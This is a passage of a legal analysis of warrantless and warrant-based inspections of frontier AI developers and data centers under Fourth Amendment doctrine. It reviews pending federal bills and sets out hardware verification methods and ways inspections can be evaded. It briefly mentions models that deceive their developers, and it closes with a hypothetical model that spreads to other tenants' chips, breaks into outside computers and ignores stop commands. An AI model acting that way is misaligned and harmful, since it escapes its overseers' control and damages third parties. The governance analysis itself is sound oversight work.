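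The evidence of danger also has gaps. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. A similar breach might not be reportable in Illinois, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

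The government would also have to explain how visits to data centers would reduce the danger. Kansas failed to make such a connection in the kennel case. An inspector in a server hall can count chips but cannot tell whether a model is likely to break into a database. The government could make this connection more easily if a law limited the computing used in training, but none of the three state laws does.

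### How AI compares with the four recognized industries

| Industry | History of official inspections | Rules written for the trade | Danger | Does a law for the trade let officials enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor | Since the 1600s | Extensive federal tax and sales rules | Long accepted as a reason for strict control | Yes |
| Firearms | Much shorter than for liquor | Federal license, required records | Violent crime | Yes |
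| Mines | Quarries since 1966 | Detailed safety standards | Among the most dangerous kinds of work | Yes, at least two to four times a year |
| Junkyards | At least 140 years, counting junk shops | Registration, fee, required records | Main market for stolen cars | Yes |
| Frontier AI | None | Disclosure, self-written safety frameworks, incident reports; private audits in Illinois from 2028 | Potentially catastrophic; actual incidents so far more limited | No |
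| Cloud computing | None | Few | Depends on the customer | No |

Frontier developers resemble the industries already recognized as closely regulated in the danger of their work and, increasingly, in the number of rules they face. But officials don't inspect them, and that difference should decide the question for now, because the exception assumes that people who enter a trade know inspectors will come. In December 2026, a frontier developer knows that it must publish documents and report incidents, and it may expect an auditor it chooses itself.

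A court that followed the Tenth Circuit's approach in the kennel case would very likely reach this result. The result is less certain under the Ninth Circuit's approach in the massage case, because that court focused mainly on whether the rules gave owners notice. But the massage permit required its holder to allow two inspections a year, and no AI law contains a similar requirement.

Even if a court held that frontier AI is closely regulated, inspectors would still need a statute that authorized entry without a warrant and passed the Burger test. Of the existing statutes that might qualify, only section 705 mentions premises.

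### Why cloud operators are further from the exception

The three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, not to those that rent out the machines. Google is covered because it develops models, but that does not make its cloud business a regulated one. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six signatories of the White House accord.

The federal government came closest to regulating cloud operators in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them to report foreign customers' large training runs. According to Lu, operators would have had to report each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The rule was still a draft when Lu wrote in 2025, and it covered reporting, not on-site inspections.

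Data centers must follow many other rules. Fire codes apply to their wiring and batteries, labor law protects their technicians, and environmental permits limit the exhaust from backup generators. Some local governments go further. Officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to halt new data centers in unincorporated areas for one year after residents complained about water, electricity and quality of life, according to the National Law Review.

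These rules add little to the case for close regulation, because most of them apply to any large building with similar equipment. The Supreme Court required warrants for fire inspections in *See* and for workplace safety inspections in *Barlow's*, so it would be odd if the same kinds of rules removed the warrant requirement here. The rules also concern the building rather than the computing done inside it, so an inspector who may test a diesel generator has no reason to open a customer's usage logs. Hill County's halt does single out data centers, but it concerns where companies may build them.

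The Stored Communications Act, the federal law that deals most directly with cloud companies, supports the operators. It limits when they may hand over customers' data and requires officials to use legal process to get it. The companies make similar promises to their customers. Lu reports that Amazon discloses customer content only when the law or a binding order requires it, and that Microsoft answers only valid legal demands. An operator working under these rules has good reason to expect officials to bring a subpoena or a warrant.

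Cloud computing is also not dangerous in the way *Patel* describes. The same company may store a hospital's records, run a shop's website and train a frontier model. An operator with a few customers who do dangerous work is much like a hotel with a few criminal guests.

The government could reply by defining the industry more narrowly. A hall with 20,000 AI chips linked for training differs from ordinary web hosting in ways that matter to an inspector, and the Tenth Circuit treated boarding kennels separately from breeders for a similar reason. The narrower definition would help the government show that the industry is dangerous, but not that it is closely regulated, because large AI data centers have even fewer rules of their own than cloud computing as a whole. Under present law, an operator that refused a warrantless inspection should win easily, while a frontier developer should probably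 win but would face a more serious argument.

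## Could Congress make AI a closely regulated industry?

Congress could probably bring frontier AI within the exception for closely regulated industries. Besides authorizing inspections, it would need detailed rules for the industry, evidence of danger and firm limits on the inspectors. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would supply some of these.

### The circularity problem

The exception for closely regulated industries rests partly on the idea that owners who expect inspections have less reason to expect privacy. But owners expect inspections because a legislature has passed a law authorizing them. If that expectation were enough to justify the inspections, every inspection law would justify itself. For example, Congress could authorize inspections of every bakery in the country and then cite the new law as proof that bakers expect them.

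The Supreme Court saw a similar problem in *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case about dialed phone numbers. In a footnote, it imagined the government announcing on national television that officials would start entering all homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court wrote that their lowered expectations would not determine what the Fourth Amendment protects, and that judges would have to ask what it ought to protect.

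The inspection cases raise the same concern. The workplace safety law in *Barlow's* expressly allowed inspectors to enter, but the Court still required a warrant. Brennan in the junkyard case and Hartz in the kennel case both refused to count an inspection clause as evidence of close regulation.

The government can answer that every closely regulated industry became one because a legislature began to regulate it. Congress first required gun dealers to get federal licenses in 1938, only 34 years before *Biswell*. When the inspector visited Waukesha's quarry in 1978, federal safety law had covered quarries for 12 years, and the statute he was enforcing had been in effect for about four months.

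The mining case also makes it hard for courts to ignore inspection clauses altogether. Marshall relied on the law's schedule of visits when he concluded that mine owners knew inspectors would come. If courts disregarded such a schedule, Congress would gain no legal advantage from writing a predictable law instead of a vague one.

Courts can avoid the circularity by using the inspection clause only to decide whether the inspections are reasonable. To decide whether the industry is closely regulated, a judge could cross out the clause and look at the rules that remain. No court has adopted this as a formal test, but it explains most of the results:

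- The mine law would still contain standards on matters such as ventilation, roof supports and explosives.
- The gun law would still require licenses and sales records, and forbid sales to certain buyers.
- The workplace safety law would still lead to many detailed standards, but they cover nearly every employer and so don't set any one trade apart.
- The hotel rules in *Patel* would still be ordinary business regulation.

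Junkyards fit the category of closely regulated industries least well, because New York had few other rules for them, but hardly anyone in *New York v. Burger* had disputed that they belonged in it.

On balance, the cases support Congress's power to bring a new and dangerous industry within the exception, but give much less support to a law that consists mainly of an inspection clause. Stewart's objection about owners already in the trade would apply to every current frontier developer, but the majority in the mining case did not accept it.

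### Three proposals in Congress

The proposals are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

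None of the three would override stronger state laws. States could therefore add their own inspection laws, which the federal government could cite in a later court case as evidence that AI is closely regulated. In November, California officials proposed independent monitors for AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The main duties in these proposals fall on developers, not on companies that only rent out computing power. A broader bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office and provided for oversight of certain chips and cloud infrastructure as well as frontier models.

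### FRONTIER: private auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that package the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful overall.

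Trahan released a revised bill in November that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors. The bill still relies on private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

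The July version shows how much access such auditors might have. Its strictest duties applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It required each of these developers to hire a licensed auditor and give it unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary mentions no power for officials to enter a building or issue a subpoena.

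A court might treat these auditors as agents of the government, because the statute would compel the audits. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds to that argument, because it required applicants for an auditor's license to submit their methods to the Commerce Department, which could grant the license only if it found the methods adequate. An auditor could lose its license for seriously departing from the approved plan.

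If the Fourth Amendment applies, the July version would easily meet the Burger test's first condition, a substantial government interest. It defined catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as the Illinois law.

The government would find it harder to show that it needs to conduct audits without a warrant. Inspectors usually go without a warrant so that their visit is a surprise, but a developer that works with the same auditor all year expects the auditor's visits. An auditor may still need to see a record before anyone can change it, though a duty to preserve records would address much of that concern.

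Finally, the law must limit inspectors well enough to replace a warrant. The approved plan would limit what auditors test, and the Commerce Department had to write minimum requirements for assessments. New York's appeals court counted regulations of this kind in favor of the state's cannabis inspections. But allowing access "at any time" limits neither the hours nor the number of demands.

The July version also seems to have given developers no way to contest an auditor's demand before penalties began. It provided a fast hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the government's position, but only for emergency orders that suspended or restricted a model. A developer that refused a demand and spent 30 days contesting it in court could owe $30 million for a single violation. If Congress extended the hearing to disputes over access and paused penalties until a ruling, the demands for records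 would probably be lawful under *Patel* even if frontier AI is not closely regulated.

Of the three proposals, FRONTIER would do the least to make AI a closely regulated industry. Without the auditors' right of access, the revised bill would mostly impose transparency and reporting duties, and it would set no binding federal standards for an inspector to enforce.

### MONITOR: approval before release

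Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the development the bill covers as the most advanced and most dangerous. Under the bill, according to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would take part in the evaluations, as under FRONTIER.

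Requiring a license that depends on the dangers of a particular model would bring frontier AI closer to gun dealing and liquor sales, where nobody can lawfully start work without official permission. Such a license would be much better evidence of close regulation than the ordinary business license in *Patel*. Every developer planning to release a model that needed one would know that someone would examine the model.

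The license would also weaken the argument for surprise inspections. A developer seeking approval must apply to the regulator, which can ask for test results and computing records and refuse approval if they are missing. A warrantless inspection at this stage would therefore have trouble meeting the necessity condition of the Burger test.

Requiring approval before release would not help the regulator find a model that a developer trained secretly or used only inside the company. Officials might have to inspect the chips in person to find an undeclared training run. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a power to do that. If Congress added one, it would have to limit the inspections separately, because a rule about when a company may release a model does not limit where or how often inspectors visit.

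### SAFE AI: government evaluators inside the company

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it does not mention inspections of data centers.

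The later discussion draft is the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Even without a right of access, these would be detailed, binding rules written for one industry, much like those for mines.

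The draft could also give inspectors a good reason to visit a data center. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could enforce limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." One such input is computing power, and inspectors can partly check compliance with a computing limit by counting chips.

Suppose CAISI limited a developer to 4 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, and the developer declared 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which is within the limit. If an inspector found another 15,000 chips, the total capacity would rise to about 4.7 × 10^25. The discovery would justify asking for the chips' logs, though it would not prove a violation, because some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. A legislature could use this reasoning to connect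 the inspection with the danger.

The Burger test does not fit permanent evaluators very well, because the Supreme Court developed it for visits. In some ways, though, permanent evaluators would be easier to defend than surprise inspectors. If every covered company had them and they tested every covered model, no official could single out a company for a bad reason. There is also a precedent in nuclear power, which the mining opinion used as an example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating plants.

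An evaluator based in the building can see far more than an inspector who visits for a morning, including product plans, personnel disputes and customers' data. To substitute for a warrant, the law would need to limit evaluators to particular models and safety records. The government would also have to explain why evaluators couldn't run their tests over a secure connection or during scheduled visits. Its best answer may be that developers often use a model internally long before they release it, so an evaluator has to be available as soon as the model is ready.

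Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. But the delay would help the government in court by giving developers time to learn the rules and officials time to publish limits on the evaluators.

Emergency halting orders would become available almost immediately. An order to stop using a model is not a search, but it would be a search if an official entered a server hall to confirm that the model had stopped. In a real emergency, the official could probably enter at once. The emergency would be a much weaker justification for a check some weeks later.

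### An inspection clause modeled on the mine law

If Congress wants officials to enter data centers without a warrant, its best model is the mine safety statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Dewey*. The table compares that statute with a possible clause for AI.

| Question | Mine safety law | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Coal and other mines | Any site, or group of linked sites, with at least 8,000 advanced AI chips |
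| What may inspectors examine? | Compliance with published safety and health standards | Chips, the links between them, and usage logs for declared or suspected large training runs; no weights, training data or user prompts |
| How often may they come? | At least two visits a year to surface mines and four to underground mines | Two routine visits a year; extra visits only to check an earlier violation or a specific written complaint |
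| At what hours? | No fixed hours | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Who inspects? | Representatives of the Secretary of Labor | Trained civilian inspectors with identification, accompanied by the operator's staff |
| For what purpose? | To find dangers and check compliance | To check reported chips and computing against the legal limits |
| What if the operator refuses? | No forced entry; the Secretary sues for a court order, and the operator may be fined | No forced entry; the agency sues for a court order, and fines start only if the operator disobeys it |

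The threshold of 8,000 chips is based on the amount of computing the law is meant to control. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 8,000 chips together perform 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about a year. The clause counts chips in linked buildings together because a developer could otherwise avoid the threshold by putting 5,000 chips in each of two linked buildings. Congress would also have to let the agency update the threshold through published rules as chips become faster.

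Unlike the mine law, the AI clause limits the number of routine visits and sets fixed hours for them. The Court has upheld laws without these limits, but including them would help answer Brennan's objections to the junkyard law. Data centers run all night, so an agency might want to visit outside the fixed hours. It could ask a judge for permission when it had a particular reason.

The clause should also require inspectors who find signs of a crime, such as falsified logs, to report them and leave any further search to officials with a criminal warrant.

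Even this clause might fail on necessity, because an operator cannot easily remove thousands of installed chips while an inspector gets a warrant. The chips are more like the badly built wall in the building code cases than the stolen cars in Burger's junkyard. But an operator can stop a training run or alter a log within minutes, so the government would have a better argument for surprise inspections when it wants to see what the machines are doing than when it wants to count them.

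Congress could weaken even that argument by requiring operators to keep logs that nobody can change without leaving a trace. That would be good regulation, but it would leave less reason to enter without a warrant. Before relying on the exception, an agency might do well to seek warrants for a few years and record how often operators refused or hid something. Kansas never sought warrants for routine kennel inspections.

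The rule on refusals is the clause's most important protection. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), another case under the mine law, a coal company complained that it would face daily fines if it challenged an order by disobeying it. The Supreme Court answered that the fines became payable only after a commission and an appeals court reviewed them. The AI clause goes further, because no fines build up before a judge rules. The judge could also order inspectors to protect trade secrets and the operator to preserve its logs in the meantime.

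Congress should also expressly authorize administrative warrants for the same inspections, so that the agency could still inspect with a warrant if a court later held that frontier AI was not closely regulated. The Texas immigration case shows the risk of omitting this authorization, because the judge found no statute that authorized the warrant the government wanted.

### Can a license require consent to inspection?

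Congress might try to avoid the problem by making every frontier developer agree to inspections as a condition of its license. Kansas did this with kennels. The state did not have to let anyone board dogs for money, so it could seem reasonable to let the state set the terms.

The objection comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In *Johnson v. Smith*, the kennel owners challenged both the license condition and the inspections. The Tenth Circuit revived both claims, and the trial judge later refused to let the condition justify the inspections.

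If that approach is right, a consent clause adds little. An inspection is lawful if it passes the Burger test and unlawful if it fails, whether or not the developer signs. The clause would still give developers notice of inspections, which helps the government show that they expect them. But a developer that has notice has not necessarily agreed to be inspected, especially if it must either sign or close.

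The government can cite some cases in its favor. In *Biswell*, the Court stressed that the gun dealer had chosen a licensed trade. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it let New York end a mother's welfare benefits after she refused a caseworker's visit to her home. But the Court also found the visit reasonable in itself, so the case does not show that a condition can make an unreasonable search constitutional.

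Two cases about property rights offer a closer comparison with AI. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could require a pesticide company to give up some control over its trade secrets in return for permission to sell its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, explaining that raisins are a healthy snack and not a dangerous pesticide.

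In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court described permission to sell pesticides, the subject of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, as a special government benefit, but said that selling raisins was not one. A frontier model that can help someone build a weapon seems more like a pesticide than a raisin, so the government could argue that permission to release it is also a special benefit. A developer would reply that writing and selling software is ordinary business, and that neither case concerned a search. This reply is stronger if the license covers all AI work, and weaker if it covers only models that tests have shown to be dangerous.

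The condition should also relate closely to the license. A regulator that must decide whether a model is safe has good reason to test it first, and *See* left open whether licensing programs may require an inspection before a company sells a product. Kansas could still inspect a kennel before licensing it for the first time. Under the MONITOR Act, each new model would need its own approval, so the regulator could examine the developer's work regularly without any general right of surprise entry. It would be much harder to justify a condition that let officials into any of the developer's buildings at any hour for as long as the developer held a license.

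A developer can consent only for itself. If it rents chips in another company's data center, its license would not waive the operator's right to refuse entry, or the rights of other tenants whose data are on the same machines. Congress would have to license the operator too, and the government would have to show that renting out computing power is dangerous enough to justify requiring consent to inspection.

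## What would a warrant to inspect an AI data center contain?

If Congress passed a law letting officials inspect large AI data centers, but a court held that the closely regulated exception did not cover these facilities, officials would need the operator's consent or an administrative warrant. Federal law already requires one or the other for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No court has issued such a warrant for an AI data center, so the following case is hypothetical.

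### The law and the site

The hypothetical law requires operators to register every site with at least 8,000 advanced AI chips, list the chips by serial number, and keep usage logs for a year. Frontier developers must report any training run that will use 10^26 operations or more. A new inspection office checks compliance. Unlike the immigration statute in the 2025 Texas case, the law expressly lets the office apply for administrative warrants.

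The office wants to inspect Site 17, which has 20,000 registered chips. The operator rents 12,000 of them to a frontier developer, 5,000 to a bank and 3,000 to a group of hospitals.

### A neutral inspection plan with numbers

There are 40 sites on the register. In the simplest plan, the office draws 5 of them at random each quarter, and every site goes back into the pool before the next draw. If the office draws *k* of *N* sites each quarter, a site's chance of at least one inspection in *q* quarters is:

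1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*q*

A quarterly draw of 5 sites out of 40 gives each site a 12.5 percent chance of being inspected that quarter and an 87.5 percent chance of being missed. The chance of being missed four times in a row is 0.875^4, or about 59 percent, so each site has about a 41 percent chance of being inspected within a year.

The largest sites can train the largest models, so the office may want to visit them more often. Each quarter, it could draw 2 of the 8 largest sites and 3 of the other 32, and still make 20 inspections a year.

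| Group | Drawn each quarter | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 sites, one pool | 5 | 41% | 66% |
| The 8 largest | 2 | 68% | 90% |
| The other 32 | 3 | 33% | 55% |

Size is a neutral criterion because it applies to every site and the office cannot change it to reach a company it dislikes. The plan could also cap routine inspections at two per site each year. If it exempted a site after one visit, the operator would know that no other routine inspection was coming that year. A site among the 8 largest has only about a 5 percent chance each year of being drawn more than twice.

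The office must be able to prove that the draw was random without letting operators predict the result. It could give the sealed result to a judge or an inspector general on the day of the draw and publish it after the quarter's inspections end.

Random selection covers only registered sites, so the office would need specific evidence to get a warrant for an unregistered one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that large data centers stand out because of their power use and waste heat, and proposes sending people to confirm what a suspected site contains.

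### The affidavit and the judge's questions

The closest existing model is the part of the U.S. Code that governs International Atomic Energy Agency inspections in the United States. An official must swear to a list of facts, including how the government selected the site. The government must have chosen the site under a general plan based on "specific neutral criteria," or have specific evidence that a required report was wrong or incomplete. The Supreme Court accepted the same two grounds in *Barlow's*.

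The affidavit for Site 17 would state that:

1. The law is in force and covers the site.
2. The office drew the site from the group of the 8 largest, and the sealed record of the draw is attached.
3. The last inspection took place 14 months ago.
4. The purpose is to check the chip inventory and the training reports, not to investigate a crime.
5. The inspectors will examine the areas and records on an attached list.
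6. The visit will begin on a weekday between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. and last no more than three days.
7. The named inspectors and outside experts will take part.

The idea of including the date of the last inspection comes from the rules for businesses that handle controlled drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a warrant application to give that date or state that nobody has inspected the business before. This information lets the judge see whether an agency keeps returning to the same company.

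Under *Camara*, the judge would ask whether the plan existed before the draw and whether the draw really selected Site 17, but would not reconsider whether 20 inspections a year is a sensible number. The judge should also ask whether the office had received any complaints about the site, and the affidavit should disclose them. If the office had received one the week before, the random draw might be a cover for a search based on weak suspicion.

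The judge would also review the scope of the request. If the office asks for "all usage logs and related records," the judge might limit the logs to the past 180 days and strike out "related records," which could mean almost anything. Under the nuclear law, a judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the affidavit covers the listed points, which leaves less room for such changes. An AI law should let the judge narrow the request, or the warrant could become the formality that Stevens described in his *Barlow's* dissent.

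### A warrant based on specific evidence

Suppose Site 17 was not drawn, but one of the operator's engineers reports 4,000 unlisted chips in Hall C and supplies photographs and a purchase order. The office could apply for a warrant on that evidence. Its affidavit would explain how the engineer knows about the chips, when the engineer last saw them, and which rule their presence would break.

This warrant would cover less of the building. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells staff that a warrant based on a complaint should normally cover only the conditions complained of. Staff may seek a broader warrant if specific evidence suggests violations elsewhere, or if the workplace is also on a current list for full inspections. The AI office could therefore inspect Hall C and its logs, but not the whole site. Within Hall C, it could ask for more detail, such as the records of a particular training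 run, because it could explain why it needed them.

Unexplained power use is weaker evidence. At 1.5 kilowatts each, Site 17's registered chips use at most 21,600 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the site were billed for 30,240 megawatt-hours, the extra 8,640 would be enough to run another 8,000 chips. The judge should ask about innocent explanations, such as ordinary servers, construction work or inefficient cooling in a hot month.

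A faster meter could show what kind of work the chips are doing. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication between chips, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

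The strength of such an alarm as evidence also depends on how common hidden training is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 monitored sites have hidden training runs. Over a day, the method would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,900, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be right. That should be ample evidence for an administrative warrant if the method performs as well on real sites.

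But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and they warn that other work with a similar pattern of power use also sets off the alarm. At Site 17 the alarm would mean little, because the developer may be running training that it has reported or that is too small to report. It would be better evidence at a site whose tenants said they only ran finished models. The office would also have to get the readings lawfully, since collecting them so often may itself be a search.

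### What the inspectors may examine

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now. The main checks are in Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, who wrote about treaties between states. They suggest that inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs and look for tampering. The warrant for Site 17 could turn such checks into the following limits:

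| Inspectors may | By | They may not |
|---|---|---|
| Count AI chips | Walking through every hall and opening racks chosen at random | Disconnect or remove equipment |
| Check serial numbers | Comparing random samples with the inventory | Record details of equipment that is not an AI chip or a link between chips |
| Sample usage logs | Reading start time, end time and number of chips for each sampled job | Read code, weights, training data, prompts or files |
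| Examine network links | Tracing cables and reading switch settings | Capture traffic or leave a device behind |

Inspectors can reduce the work of checking serial numbers by sampling. If 2 percent of the 20,000 listed chips are missing or fake, inspectors who look for 150 chips picked at random from the inventory have a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one problem.

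That sample cannot reveal chips that the operator left off the inventory. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks at random and check whether every chip inside is on the list. Unlisted chips matter more than listed chips that are missing when the law limits large training runs or requires reports of them.

A label with the right number does not prove that a chip is genuine. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and used dummy servers with copied labels to deceive inspectors. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore advises inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives, confirm that equipment works and examine labels for tampering. A stronger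 check is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

For the logs, the warrant could use a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The operator shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation. Over 180 days, 20,000 chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69.4 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that a little over 17 million chip-hours were idle or went to other work, no run that large could have taken place at Site 17 alone in those 180 days. They can then stop reading logs, although the developer could still have split a run between sites or started it earlier.

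An inspector can tell from the network links whether separate groups of chips could work on one job. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything outside. Such a group could run a finished text model but would be of little use in a large training run. If the operator says that the bank's chips are separate from the developer's, the inspector can check by looking for a fast cable between them.

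Some stronger methods do not belong in this warrant. Inspectors could check a log by rerunning a sample of the logged work, but they would need the developer's code and data, and a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the main connection between a data center and the outside world. Permission for a three-day visit would not cover such continuous surveillance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that monitoring devices of this kind still need much research, whereas whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little preparation.

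### Protecting other tenants and using outside experts

The bank and the hospitals have their own rights in their data, and nobody suspects them of anything. The operator could replace tenants' names in the logs with codes before inspectors see them. Inspectors would learn that Tenant B used 2,000 chips for nine hours, but not who Tenant B was or what the job did. If a job looked suspicious, they could ask the judge for permission to identify that tenant. The tenant should have a chance to object before anyone opens its files.

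The warrant could also require the operator's staff to open the other tenants' racks while inspectors watch. It should require the operator to notify those tenants afterward, because they will not otherwise know there was an inspection they could object to.

The office may not employ people who can read switch settings or recognize an altered chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department accredit private auditors for export inspections because its own staff is small. Congress should say clearly that outside experts may enter. In the early 1980s, the Tenth Circuit held that the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA send private contractors into a Stauffer Chemical plant, because the law authorized only the agency's own representatives.

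The warrant should name each expert, as the nuclear law requires for international inspectors, and require an official to be present throughout. Experts who work for a competitor of the developer should not take part. The others should promise not to use or disclose what they see. The same limits on scope should apply to them, because they would be acting for the government.

### From entry to report

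At 9 a.m. on the first day, two officials and two experts arrive, show their identification and hand over the warrant. They check the identity of the operator's representatives, walk through the halls and begin sampling. In a locked room off Hall C, they find racks holding 1,600 chips that are not on the inventory.

Under a warrant to count chips, inspectors could record serial numbers and trace cables, but they could not open files on the machines to see what the chips were doing. OSHA tells its inspectors that they can seek a second warrant if they see other violations in plain view during a limited inspection, and the AI office could do the same. The office would need a criminal warrant to gather evidence for a prosecution.

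The end of the inspection should follow the drug inspection provisions of the U.S. Code, which require inspectors to carry out the warrant and return it to the judge within ten days, unless the judge allows longer. If they take anything, they must leave a receipt and give the judge a written inventory. For Site 17, that inventory should also list every log file they copied, since copying a file leaves nothing missing.

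The office then writes a report giving the number of chips checked, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any recommended follow-up. The nuclear law exempts inspection information from public-records requests. An AI law would need a similar exemption, because even a floor plan and a list of network links could help a competitor or a thief.

### If the operator refuses

An operator asked for consent may refuse without penalty, and the nuclear law allows it to do so "for any reason or no reason." But under that law, willfully refusing to obey a warrant can lead to a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

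That would be a small cost for a large data center. If Site 17 rents out 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it earns $960,000 a day. A judge's power to punish contempt, meaning disobedience of a court order, is more flexible. For civil contempt, the judge can impose fines that grow until the company obeys. Criminal contempt punishes a past refusal.

When an employer appears to refuse to obey a warrant, OSHA tells its inspectors to ask whether the employer is refusing, write down what happened and leave. The agency's lawyers then help decide what to do next. In unusual cases, the agency can ask a US marshal to accompany the inspectors. If the lawyers seek a contempt order, the operator can argue that the warrant was invalid, but it risks a penalty if it loses. A safer course is to ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant before the inspection, if there is time.

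The operator may have no time to respond if the government obtained the warrant *ex parte*, without notice to the operator. Congress should expressly authorize *ex parte* warrants. OSHA (1980) recounted that six months after *Barlow's*, a federal court stopped the agency from seeking them because it thought OSHA's regulation did not allow them. *Smith Steel Casting Company*, a decision of the commission that hears OSHA cases, describes a similar problem at a Texas steel plant, where the Fifth Circuit held in 1984 that a warrant was invalid because the regulations then in force did not provide for *ex parte* applications.

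OSHA's current regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, makes *ex parte* warrants the preferred kind. It also lets officials get one before the first visit if, for example, the inspection needs experts or special equipment, as most data center inspections would.

### Remedies for an unlawful search

If inspectors go beyond the warrant, or the warrant is invalid, a court can order them to stop and to return or destroy what they took. In a criminal case, the court may also exclude the evidence, unless officials reasonably relied on the warrant or, as in *Krull*, on the law authorizing the inspection.

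Exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence is less certain in a civil case about fines or an order to stop a training run. In the steel plant case, the Fifth Circuit left the commission to decide what evidence it would consider. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to exclude such evidence from civil deportation hearings. It reasoned that exclusion should not force officials to ignore a continuing violation, and gave a leaking hazardous waste dump as an example. The government could make the same argument about a dangerous model that is still running. The argument would be weaker if the government only wanted to fine the operator for a late report.

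None of these remedies helps much if an inspector leaks model weights or details of how a developer trains its models. A court cannot make a competitor forget what it has learned, and the Supreme Court has made it hard to win damages from federal officials personally. The limits in the warrant therefore protect an AI company better than any remedy after the search.

### Emergency entry

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, the developer reports that one of its models has started jobs on other tenants' chips at Site 17 and is breaking into outside computers. Commands to stop it have failed, and the operator's night staff will not disconnect the halls without approval from managers they cannot reach.

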